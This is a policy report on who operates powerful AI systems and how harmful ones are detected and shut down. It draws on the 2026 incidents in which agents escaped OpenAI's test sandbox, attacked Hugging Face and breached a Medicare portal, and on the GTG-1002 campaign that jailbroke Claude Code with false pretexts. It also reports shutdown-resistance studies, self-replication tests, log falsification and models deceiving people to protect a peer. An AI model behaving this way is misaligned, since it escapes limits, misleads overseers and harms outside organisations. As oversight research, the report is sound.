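The research organisation Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models since January 2026 have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which is similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 the average lag was about three months and 7 points, according to an earlier Epoch AI analysis, so the gap has widened only slightly.

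The lag is longer for breaking into computers, which matters more here than general ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) compares models on 70 short tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the longer attacks, it matched a closed model nearly seven months older. In one 32-step attack, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it kept pace with a newer closed model, Claude Opus 4.6, up to step 11 and then stalled.

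AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released during most of 2025, so the gap appears to have narrowed. But in October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber ability at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. The two organisations use different tests, so it is hard to tell whether the gap has widened again. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks when it came out, though it was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

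A developer cannot reverse the release of a model's weights, because people who have downloaded them can run them on private machines and pass copies to others. The developer of a hosted model can monitor requests, block dangerous ones, ban users or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this with downloaded copies. Only the safeguards trained into the model remain, and AISI reports that these barely hindered its own tests of recent open models.

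The same independence has legitimate uses, as AISI also points out. A hospital or a bank can run an open model without sending its data to anyone, and researchers can study how the model works.

Running such a model is cheap. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with comparable closed models. In 2025 Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. Someone using one at home might go unnoticed by everyone except the victims. A user who tried to make the model improve itself would be easier to notice, because he would need as many chips as a thief would. He would also be competing with developers who started with a better model.

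### Customers of hosted models

Paying customers can use newer models than the open-weight ones, without owning any chips. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation of this kind, which the company detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed in November. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, a tool that lets the Claude model write and run software, to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. It succeeded in a handful of cases.

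The human operators chose the targets and built software that divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. They also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Claude then examined the targets' networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Human operators approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in, using stolen passwords to go deeper into a network and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes. The operators still had to check its results because it often overstated them, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting publicly available information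 as an important discovery.

The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. At its peak, the campaign made several requests a second, far more than people could have typed. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. The bans ended the group's use of Claude through those accounts, but there is evidence that the group had already passed its access to some victims' networks to other teams, whose access the bans could not revoke.

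This account depends on the records of one company, which could see how the group used Claude but not what else the group did. The estimate of 80 to 90 per cent is approximate because it is based on the pace and volume of the requests. The campaign does not appear to have been isolated. A public catalogue of computer threats lists 37 GTG labels for Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, though the labels do not indicate how serious each case was.

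GTG-1002 used Claude for espionage and did not try to make it more capable. A host might find it harder to detect a customer using its model to improve a second one on other chips. Attacking other people's networks is suspicious in itself, whereas designing a better training method is ordinary, legal work for many customers. The host might see nothing unusual until the customer used the second model to do harm.

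### Do malicious actors always trail defenders?

The evidence on open-weight models is somewhat reassuring. If outsiders remain several months behind, developers and security teams can use the better models to find and fix weaknesses first. AISI describes this gap as preparation time for defenders.

Faster progress could increase the defenders' advantage. At thirtyfold growth a year, roughly the combined rate of AI progress given earlier, a four-month lag is about a threefold gap. If a leading developer made three years of such progress in four months, the same lag would be a gap of about 27,000-fold. An outsider who began improving his own model would start late, with fewer chips, and would probably never catch up.

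Attackers can succeed with a system that lags behind the best, because they only have to beat the defences of a particular target, and many organisations are slow to improve these. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a model months behind the best, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

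People who work with open models disagree about how much this matters. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system which stops one attack can fend off millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a break-in by OpenAI's systems. Papadatos, who opposes the open release of dangerous capabilities, calls Delangue's claim overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right about different victims, as Delangue's argument works best for organisations that can install new defences as quickly as Hugging Face can.

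Operators who rent a model get the same one as other customers. GTG-1002 had a version of Claude Code as good as any that the companies it attacked could buy. Its disadvantage was that the host could monitor its use and cut off its access.

The argument is very weak when the malicious actor leads the best-equipped AI project. That person has the strongest system, and the defenders are employees, auditors and officials who depend on that person for access or have to use a weaker system. Competing developers could restore some balance if their own models were nearly as good. Forethought noted in April 2025 that three companies had at some point led a difficult science benchmark, so none was alone in the lead. But a rival with an equally good model still cannot see what another company is doing internally.

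#### Claude Mythos and the risk of coups

The release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a practical example of this argument. AISI counts Mythos and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing. Anthropic decided not to release Mythos to the public and instead gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair weaknesses before attackers had anything comparable.

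Some people think Mythos makes coups more likely, because a model that finds and exploits weaknesses by itself reduces the number of accomplices a plotter needs. A small group might disrupt communications or other infrastructure at a decisive moment without recruiting a team of expert hackers. Similar abilities will probably spread to other companies and eventually to open models. But Glasswing gives defenders a head start and builds working relationships between the developer and the companies that run important infrastructure, which could be valuable in an emergency.

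Mythos does not supply most of what a coup needs. The hacking route to a coup that Forethought describes depends on armed forces having widely deployed autonomous weapons, and in 2025 they had not deployed enough. A group that only disrupted communications would still have to take and keep control of the government. Mythos therefore seems to have raised the risk of sabotage by a small group more than the risk of a successful coup.

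Its restricted release is more relevant to exclusive access. One private company decided which organisations could use a strategically important model, and some of the company's own staff had access before any of those organisations did. A wide release would have made access less concentrated but given attackers the same abilities. Forethought's preferred compromise is to share dangerous capabilities with several independent, trusted groups. Glasswing partly does this, although the company still chooses the groups.

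The table compares what each kind of operator would need in order to run a self-improving system.

| Operator | Starts with | Lacks | Compute for self-improvement | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of an AI project or a state | For a project head, the best models, staff and chips; for a head of state, legal authority and armed forces | For a project head, control of the armed forces; for a head of state, often a leading project | Already available within a large project | Staff, boards, auditors, courts and rival developers, if they have access |
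| Thief of weights | A finished model, perhaps without safeguards | The developer's latest methods, and usually chips | A small share allows slow progress; a state may have its own | The developer, cloud companies and intelligence services |
| User of an open-weight model | A model about four months behind the best in general ability | The newest models and methods, and usually chips | Little to run a model, far more to improve one | Possibly nobody, until the user rents many chips or attacks someone |
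| Paying customer of a hosted model | Use of a current public model | The weights, and control over the account | The host's for running the model; the customer's own for training a second one | The host, though AI research may look innocent |

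## What changes when the operator wants the system to keep running

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical mid-sized firm that licenses a leading AI model, trains it further for commercial hacking and runs it on rented capacity at a data centre. Over several weeks, the system breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments as "consulting fees". It also sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

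The firm in this story doesn't know what its system is doing. The same system on the same machines could be a good deal easier or harder to stop under a different kind of operator.

| Operator | Reaction to the harm | Reaction to a request to stop | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating | Stops the system | Agrees, and helps to find any copies | Noticing the harm |
| No longer watching | None, because the operator doesn't know | Agrees, but may have lost the means to stop it | Finding the operator, and then the system |
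| Profiting and silent | Keeps the system running | Delays, disputes the facts and gives in when resisting costs too much | Concealment and legal argument |
| Hostile | Wanted the harm | Refuses, and has prepared to refuse | Overcoming the operator |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was a cooperating operator in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, with open internet access and some safety filters turned off. In 10 of the runs, an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. The full response time was longer because the agents had acted before anyone noticed. An operator that reported nothing would delay detection, and a hostile one could also make containment take weeks instead of an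 hour.

If an operator has stopped watching a system but still pays its bills, a phone call or a cancelled bank card could be enough to shut it down. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes a harder case, which it calls "launch-and-detach", where the system pays for itself, moves to new machines and adapts without anyone directing it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that no single party has the authority to shut down a population of such systems spread across many organisations' machines. It suggests that whoever deploys a system should limit its spending and the number of its copies in advance, which a careless operator might accept, but a hostile operator would remove those limits.

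### What a system alone would lack

To spread without human help, a system would need its own weights, money, machines to run on, and a way to keep its access to those machines. AISI's *RepliBench* tests these abilities separately, in 20 families of tasks that mostly use simulated services. The best of the seven models in the first round had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the families, and on the hardest versions of 9. The models were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency. But they all failed the identity check required to use ordinary financial services, and AISI concluded that they would face significant barriers there "without human enablers".

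A malicious operator is a human enabler who can open a bank account, register a company and sign a lease in his own name. Even the deceived firm in Colgan and colleagues' example gives its system an identity, because the system creates new accounts under the firm's verified billing details. An operator with his own premises can run the system on machines that no cloud company can disconnect. If a landlord asks why the building uses so much electricity, or a bank asks about a payment, he can give a plausible answer. If someone asks him to turn the machines off, he can lock the door and demand a court order.

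Models' success rates on these tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI still thought that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, and it had no evidence of any model trying to replicate spontaneously. In tests from the third quarter of 2025, AISI found that the best models could obtain money and compute but struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. An operator who owns the machines would install the models and keep them running.

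In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Palisade Research, an American organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, told AI agents to break into deliberately vulnerable computers and set up a working copy of a model there. In some tests the copy then had to do the same to the next computer. Over 12 months the success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent for Anthropic's leading models and from 0 to 33 per cent for OpenAI's, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. The Anthropic and OpenAI models copied the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model, rather than their own.

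Outside experts told Live Science that moving such large files would produce suspicious traffic on a monitored network, and that the most powerful models need too much hardware to spread this way. But if a model does spread, shutting down one computer is no longer enough to stop it (Euronews, 2026).

The researchers supplied the instruction, the tools and the easy targets, so the test is weak evidence that an AI system would replicate on its own initiative. It is better evidence about a hostile operator, who would give the same instruction, though usually against better-defended targets. Palisade warns that even people with few resources may soon be able to deploy such agents.

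*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, calls the evidence for autonomous replication speculative. It discusses two studies from 2025 that point in opposite directions. Neither showed a model replicating for long without human help while also having to find resources, avoid detection and obtain more compute. A hostile operator provides that help, so the weakness of the evidence is less reassuring when the operator is hostile.

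*Self-Sovereign Agent* describes stopping a spreading system as a race, in which the system survives if it starts new copies faster than responders stop them. If the system can start four copies a day on its own and responders can stop five, the number of copies falls by one a day until none are left. If an operator pays for two more machines each day, the number grows by one a day instead. The operator could get the same result by obstructing the responders until they can stop only three copies a day.

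### Whose instructions the system follows

Palisade also ran the best-known test of whether AI models resist being switched off, which Thorstad (2026) reviews sceptically in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Palisade asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 did so in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

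Telling the models to comply with a shutdown reduced their rate of resistance to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the researchers said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent. Researchers at Google DeepMind then gave three models clearer instructions, including how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared. It did not return when the researchers told the models that a more capable system would replace them.

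A participant in a one-week project for BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, repeated part of this work with o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. The model resisted shutdown in about 15 per cent of 100 runs, compared with 23 per cent in Palisade's larger sample. It never resisted in another 100 runs with DeepMind's clearer instructions, but a model that resisted 1 per cent of the time would still have about a 37 per cent chance of never resisting in 100 runs.

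Palisade and DeepMind broadly agree that the models were trying to finish the task rather than to survive. A cooperating operator can therefore mostly solve the problem by writing better instructions. But a hostile operator can leave out the sentence about shutdown or tell the system to ignore everyone else's requests to stop. A model that reliably follows its operator's instructions would then be harder for others to shut down, unless its developer had trained it to refuse such orders and the operator could not undo that training.

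Thorstad doubts that the results tell us much about catastrophes. The study used only one kind of task, harmless maths problems, and one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance to shutdown. He also questions the older theoretical argument that a capable system will avoid shutdown because staying on helps with almost any goal. A system may have several goals, and if one of them is people's welfare, it has a reason to let people switch it off when continuing would lead to disaster. The argument therefore needs extra assumptions about which goals a system has and how it weighs them. A hostile operator could make those assumptions true by giving his system a goal that leaves out everyone else's welfare.

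A more recent experiment would worry even an operator who cooperates with a shutdown. Fortune (2026) describes a working paper from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz. Researchers gave seven models a task that would shut down another AI model. All seven acted to protect the other model, and the researchers say this included deceiving people, disabling the shutdown and copying the other model's weights elsewhere. If this also happens outside the laboratory, AI that an organisation relies on to carry out an emergency shutdown may obstruct it. As with Palisade's first results, however, clearer instructions might remove much of the effect.

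### Why a profitable system stays on

An operator who profits from a harmful system has to decide each day whether to leave it running. Let *B* be his benefit from another day, *F* the penalty for that day if the authorities hold him liable, and *p* the chance that they do. If he cares only about his own gains and losses, he keeps the system running as long as

*B* > *p* × *F*

Suppose the system earns the operator $2 million a day and the penalty is $20 million a day, but he thinks he has only a 5 per cent chance of having to pay it. His expected penalty is $1 million a day, so he expects to gain $1 million a day by leaving the system on. He would make the same choice even if the system cost hospitals $300 million a day, because his calculation leaves out the harm to other people.

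To change the operator's mind, the authorities would have to raise the chance of liability above 10 per cent or the penalty above $40 million a day. Raising the chance is often easier once they know who he is. If a formal order convinced him that he had a 50 per cent chance of paying, his expected penalty would rise to $10 million a day and he should switch the system off at once. So this operator does most of his damage before anyone identifies him and has a strong reason to stay silent.

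Self-improvement weakens the deterrent over time. If the system's growing capability doubled the operator's benefit every four months, he would be making $16 million a day after a year. The same order, with its 50 per cent chance of a $20 million penalty, would no longer deter him.

Fines also stop deterring a company once it can't pay them. At $20 million a day, a company with $100 million in assets owes all of it after five days. After that, the owners have nothing more to lose by keeping the system running, unless they are personally liable or could go to prison.

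Real operators usually care about more than this. Many would stop out of conscience or to protect their reputation, and their employees might report them, which raises *p*. But the calculation explains why a system can stay on even though turning it off would benefit almost everyone. It explains less about a hostile operator, who has little reason to worry about a fine if he expects to control the courts soon.

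### An owner who can be ordered to stop

Colgan and colleagues set misuse aside in their study of emergency shutdowns. They argue that misuse and ordinary system failures "have owners who can be ordered to act", whereas a system that has escaped human control may not. This is a serious objection to the idea that a malicious operator makes shutdown harder. Police can arrest the operator and question his colleagues, and a court can freeze his bank account. Everything he supplies to the system also helps investigators find it, since a lease has an address and a company has records.

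In two cases, a system with an owner is probably easier to stop than one that nobody owns. In the first, the operator runs the system for profit in a country with functioning courts. He has something to lose, so a court order gives him a reason to shut it down. In the second, the operator is careless but still has the means to stop the system.

Legal action works less well if nobody knows who the owner is, because investigators first have to trace the machines or the money. They may succeed, but the system keeps running in the meantime. Even when the owner is known, a court order takes time. Colgan and colleagues warn that the people running a data centre may be unwilling to shut it down, unreachable or compromised, and that a court order could overcome their refusal only after a delay. The worst of the harm may be done by then.

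A court may have no power over an owner abroad. The group that used Claude to attack about 30 organisations in 2025 was, according to Anthropic, sponsored by the Chinese state. An American judge could not realistically have ordered its members to stop, though Anthropic could close their accounts because the model ran under its control. If the group had run its own copy in China, Anthropic would not have had that option. Colgan and colleagues limit their study to US domestic authority, so their argument about owners does not settle such cases.

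The objection fails when the owner controls the authorities. If a president uses an AI system to seize power unlawfully, the officials who should order the shutdown may work for him. Someone would have to defy him first, and the system might already have replaced many of the people who could.

Ordering an owner to stop a system also assumes that he can. After months of self-improvement, he may no longer be able to.

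### Whether the operator stays in control

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a gap between what AI systems can do and society's combined ability to understand, monitor and interrupt them. They write it as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where t is time. They acknowledge that nobody has an agreed way to measure either quantity, and that a widening gap does not prove that control has failed, because the existing safeguards may have some margin. A hostile operator starts with less of that margin. Outside auditors, regulators and sceptical employees all contribute to C_control, and he has to keep them away from the system in order to hide what he is doing.

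People who study AI-enabled coups disagree about whether a successful one would make a later takeover by the AI itself less likely. Some argue that it would, because the system had the chance to take a country for itself and gave the power to the coup leader instead, which suggests that it was loyal. The leader would also have ended the race between developers at home, so he could be more careful with the next system.

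The opposing argument is that a coup requires almost everything that makes AI hard to control. Most people would oppose the plan, so the coup's leader can't have many people check his AI systems. He may train those systems to conceal their loyalties and pass audits, skills they could later use against him. He may also follow plans he doesn't fully understand, because no independent person can examine them. If rival countries are close behind, he still has a reason to rush after he wins.

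After a successful coup, a system's obedience is weak evidence of its loyalty if a disloyal system would also have good reasons to obey for now. Suppose the leader initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that his system was loyal, and that a loyal system would certainly hand him power. If a disloyal system would do so only one time in ten, receiving power should raise his confidence in its loyalty to about 91 per cent. But a disloyal system might gain from keeping a human leader in place for a while, for instance to deal with foreign governments. If it would hand over power nine times in ten, his confidence should rise only to about 53 per cent.

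Outsiders might find it hard to tell whether the leader or his AI adviser was in charge. The leader could give speeches and sign orders for years while the adviser wrote all of them, and he might not realise he had lost control until he tried to overrule it. He would then want to help shut it down, but he would already have removed the off switch and dismissed the staff who knew how to use it.

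## Detecting the danger and deciding to act

Stopping a harmful system takes five steps. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to a particular system and operator, decide what to stop, carry out that decision, and verify that no copy is still running. Each step requires different information, which is held by different people.

| Step | Information needed | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
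| Detect | Signs that a system is doing harm or is about to | The victims, the operator, and the companies whose networks and machines the system uses |
| Attribute | Which model is responsible, where it runs and who controls it | The operator, the developer and the cloud company |
| Decide | How certain the evidence is, how bad the harm could get and what a stop would cost | Mostly the operator, though officials may have the authority to overrule him |
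| Execute | Where every copy runs and how to cut it off | The operator and the cloud company |
| Verify | Whether any copy, stolen password or hidden account remains | The operator in part, and possibly nobody in full |

If each step begins only when the one before it ends, response time is the sum of the five:

R = T(detect) + T(attribute) + T(decide) + T(execute) + T(verify)

A shutdown switch that works in a minute does little good if detecting the danger takes three months. In practice, though, people can act before they finish investigating. A hospital can disconnect its own network before it knows who is attacking it, and a company can pause one of its systems before it understands what went wrong.

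In 2026, several AI companies found that their own systems had broken into other organisations' computers. These incidents give some real measurements of the first three steps, at least when the operator did not intend the harm.

### How long detection took

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw. Of these, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. AI agents looking for a way to cheat broke out of their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

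The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Staff let the test continue. |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that someone has taken over a software server, and they take it offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server. |
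| 11 July | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face machine. |
| 12 July | Less than 13 hours after that command, they have administrator access to several groups of Hugging Face machines. |
| 13 July | The attack ends. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19 July | A third alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents again. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, informs Hugging Face and begins containment. |

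An alert is only useful if the person who receives it understands it. OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged a problem two weeks before the attack. The staff who investigated on 27 June found that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network, but they advised that the test did not need to stop. After the second alert, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not realise what the messages between agents meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

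OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI built the system knowing what to look for, and the earlier alerts had reached staff too.

Hugging Face noticed the attack without OpenAI's help, at most five days after the first command ran on its machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a language model that sorts through security signals. The attack took place over a weekend, and the company has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. Five days is fast compared with the other incidents of 2026, but the agents gained administrator access in less than 13 hours.

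OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so it did not stop it. METR reports that the activity wound down after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, but could not establish why so many ended then.

Detection took much longer in Australia. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

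- OpenAI recorded the break-in by 12 August, up to 55 days after it happened.
- On 10 September, 29 days later, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.
- The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later.
- The agency's security team confirmed the flaw in the portal on 15 September.
- The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

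The government therefore went 84 days without being notified, and its own systems had not detected the break-in. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*, OpenAI discovered the break-in during a review prompted partly by the Hugging Face attack. Without that attack, the Medicare break-in might have gone undetected for much longer.

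The damage seems to have been small. The portal contained aggregate statistics, and both OpenAI and the government say they have no evidence that the agent reached patient records. But the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that the agent had run into blocks and worked around them. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) also reports that Google and Meta have disclosed incidents in which their agents accessed outside systems.

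Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. The earliest incident was in April, at least 91 days before the disclosure.

Companies can react to such incidents much faster once they look for them as they happen. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, OpenAI told an Australian parliamentary hearing in October that it now monitors models in real time during tests, and that this had enabled it to alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. This is only one case, and OpenAI was under considerable public pressure by then.

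### Tracing the harm to an operator

On 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but did not know which model had carried them out, or whether it was a hosted model with bypassed safeguards or an open-weight one. The company first tried to analyse the log with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack code. It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

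Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or roughly one every 22 seconds. At that rate, people cannot follow an attack by reading the log as it grows, so they need a suitable AI model ready beforehand to summarise it.

The two companies solved the case by sharing what they had found. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files that its agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. While investigating, it had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. With those clues, Hugging Face might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI by itself, but it could hardly have recognised the main model from its behaviour, because the model was an internal prototype used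 by only a few OpenAI staff.

### What a hostile operator would change

None of these incidents involved a hostile operator. OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing and told the victims after it found out, though too slowly in Australia's case. If a hostile operator can keep his staff quiet, detection depends on the victims and on the companies whose services he uses.

Victims can sometimes detect an attack within days, as Hugging Face did, but they can also miss one for 12 weeks, as happened with the Medicare agent. An operator who tries to hide could remain undetected for much longer, though these incidents don't establish how long. Detection also depends on the kind of harm. The Medicare agent copied some files and left the portal working, whereas people would notice sooner if an operator used his system to cut off a city's electricity.

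The operator would probably gain most by making himself hard to identify. OpenAI's agents left the name of a company server in the victim's records, whereas a careful operator would rent machines through front companies and route his traffic through other people's computers. He could also change his own logs. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it checked by making it look as if they had run different commands, though always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its automated graders and monitors ultimately saw. These two findings are hard to reconcile, unless they refer to different attempts or different records. Investigators of a hostile operator would face a simpler problem, because he would own all these records.

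Self-improvement has no victim to report it. Suppliers might notice the chip purchases, and the electricity company might notice the demand, but an honest developer's purchases and demand would look the same. Only staff or auditors with access to the system could easily tell the difference.

Response time also starts only with the first harmful action. If an operator's software doubles in efficiency every four months and he hides it for a year before using it against anyone, it will be eight times as efficient by then. Even a quick response would face a much more capable system than existed a year earlier.

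### Why the decision is hard

Network scans, attempts to exploit software flaws and the use of stolen passwords can all be part of research, crime or espionage. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff correctly concluded that the suspicious activity came from a research test, which made it seem less urgent. Hugging Face reported the resulting attack to law enforcement. GTG-1002, the group that used Claude for espionage in 2025, told the model that the work was a test of defences. A company manager can deal with a faulty experiment, but the police handle crimes, and an attack by another state also involves diplomats and intelligence services. If nobody knows which it is, each may wait for another to act.

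Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that governments should first consider enforcing existing laws against breaking into computers. Such laws usually require intent, which is hard to prove if nobody told the agents to break in. A malicious operator would have that intent, so he would be easier to prosecute than OpenAI if investigators could find him and prove what he had ordered.

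The purpose of an attack can remain unclear even to people who can read the agents' reasoning. OpenAI says its agents were trying to find the solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to understand the program that scored their answers. Both had weeks to study the transcripts, but officials dealing with an attack in progress would not have that long.

#### False alarms

Suppose a monitoring system checks 10 million agent runs a day, of which 10 are dangerous. It catches all 10 but wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless runs. Staff then receive about 1,010 alarms a day, of which only about 1 per cent are real. After dismissing so many false alarms, they may well dismiss a real one.

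Whether to stop a system on such evidence depends on the cost of being wrong. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *L* the loss that stopping now would prevent if it is real, and *C* the cost of stopping. A stop is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *C*

When *p* is 1 per cent, pausing a test at a cost of $1,000 is worthwhile if it could prevent a loss of more than $100,000. Shutting down a data centre at a cost of $50 million would have to prevent a loss of more than $5 billion to be worthwhile. The same alarm can therefore justify pausing one test but not shutting down a data centre that runs other people's services. More evidence of danger would raise *p*, but the harm may grow while investigators collect it.

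OpenAI may have made its decision on 27 June because the staff on duty did not imagine what the agents would do next. The consequences of a false alarm do not explain the decision very well, because OpenAI could have stopped one test with little loss.

OpenAI's new rule makes this kind of mistake less likely. If a severe alarm goes off and the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. Thirty minutes is short compared with the 13 hours the agents needed at Hugging Face. But the rule relies on people who want to apply it. A hostile operator would ignore the alarm, and if the authorities asked about it, he would have a prepared innocent explanation that would take them days to check.

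#### Evidence inside a private company

The Hugging Face investigation also shows how much outsiders depend on the operator. METR sent two employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, starting on 29 July. They received about 1,300 transcripts, each so long that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the period they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI's own investigation process was outside their remit.

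METR says it stands by its conclusions and that OpenAI was forthcoming. It also says it knew its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some editing and redaction decisions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

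This degree of access would help outsiders find the causes of an incident. It would be less useful for deciding whether to stop a system that was still causing harm, unless investigators could get it within hours. A hostile operator would not grant it voluntarily.

Even a company willing to share what it knows may wait too long to do so. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Australian hearing that staff had treated the Medicare break-in as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes his conclusion that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

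### Warning levels

Agreeing in advance on what should cause alarm can speed up decisions. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes a scale with five warning levels above a baseline of zero. The scale uses seven indicators that people may be losing control of AI: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual changes in behaviour.

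| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indicators observed anywhere |
| 1, low | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators in the same system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
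| 5, emergency | Controls have fundamentally failed, corrections do not work and harm occurs on a large scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues did not say which level applied in February 2026. The Hugging Face attack five months later is hard to place on their scale. The agents were taking part in a test, which suggests level 1, but they broke into another company's working systems, acquired resources without permission and tried to deceive the program that scored them, which looks more like level 3 or 4.

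A system that someone deliberately directs could fall almost anywhere on the scale, depending on whose permission counts. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define loss of control as a system's departure from its authorised limits, and treat malicious use as a separate risk. If the operator sets those limits, a system that steals money on his orders stays within them and remains at level 0, no matter how much it steals.

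If the law sets the limits, the same theft is an unauthorised acquisition of resources. If the system also deceived its victims and manipulated a bank employee, it would show three indicators in one case and cause measurable harm, which is enough to suggest level 4. It could reach level 5 if only the operator could stop it.

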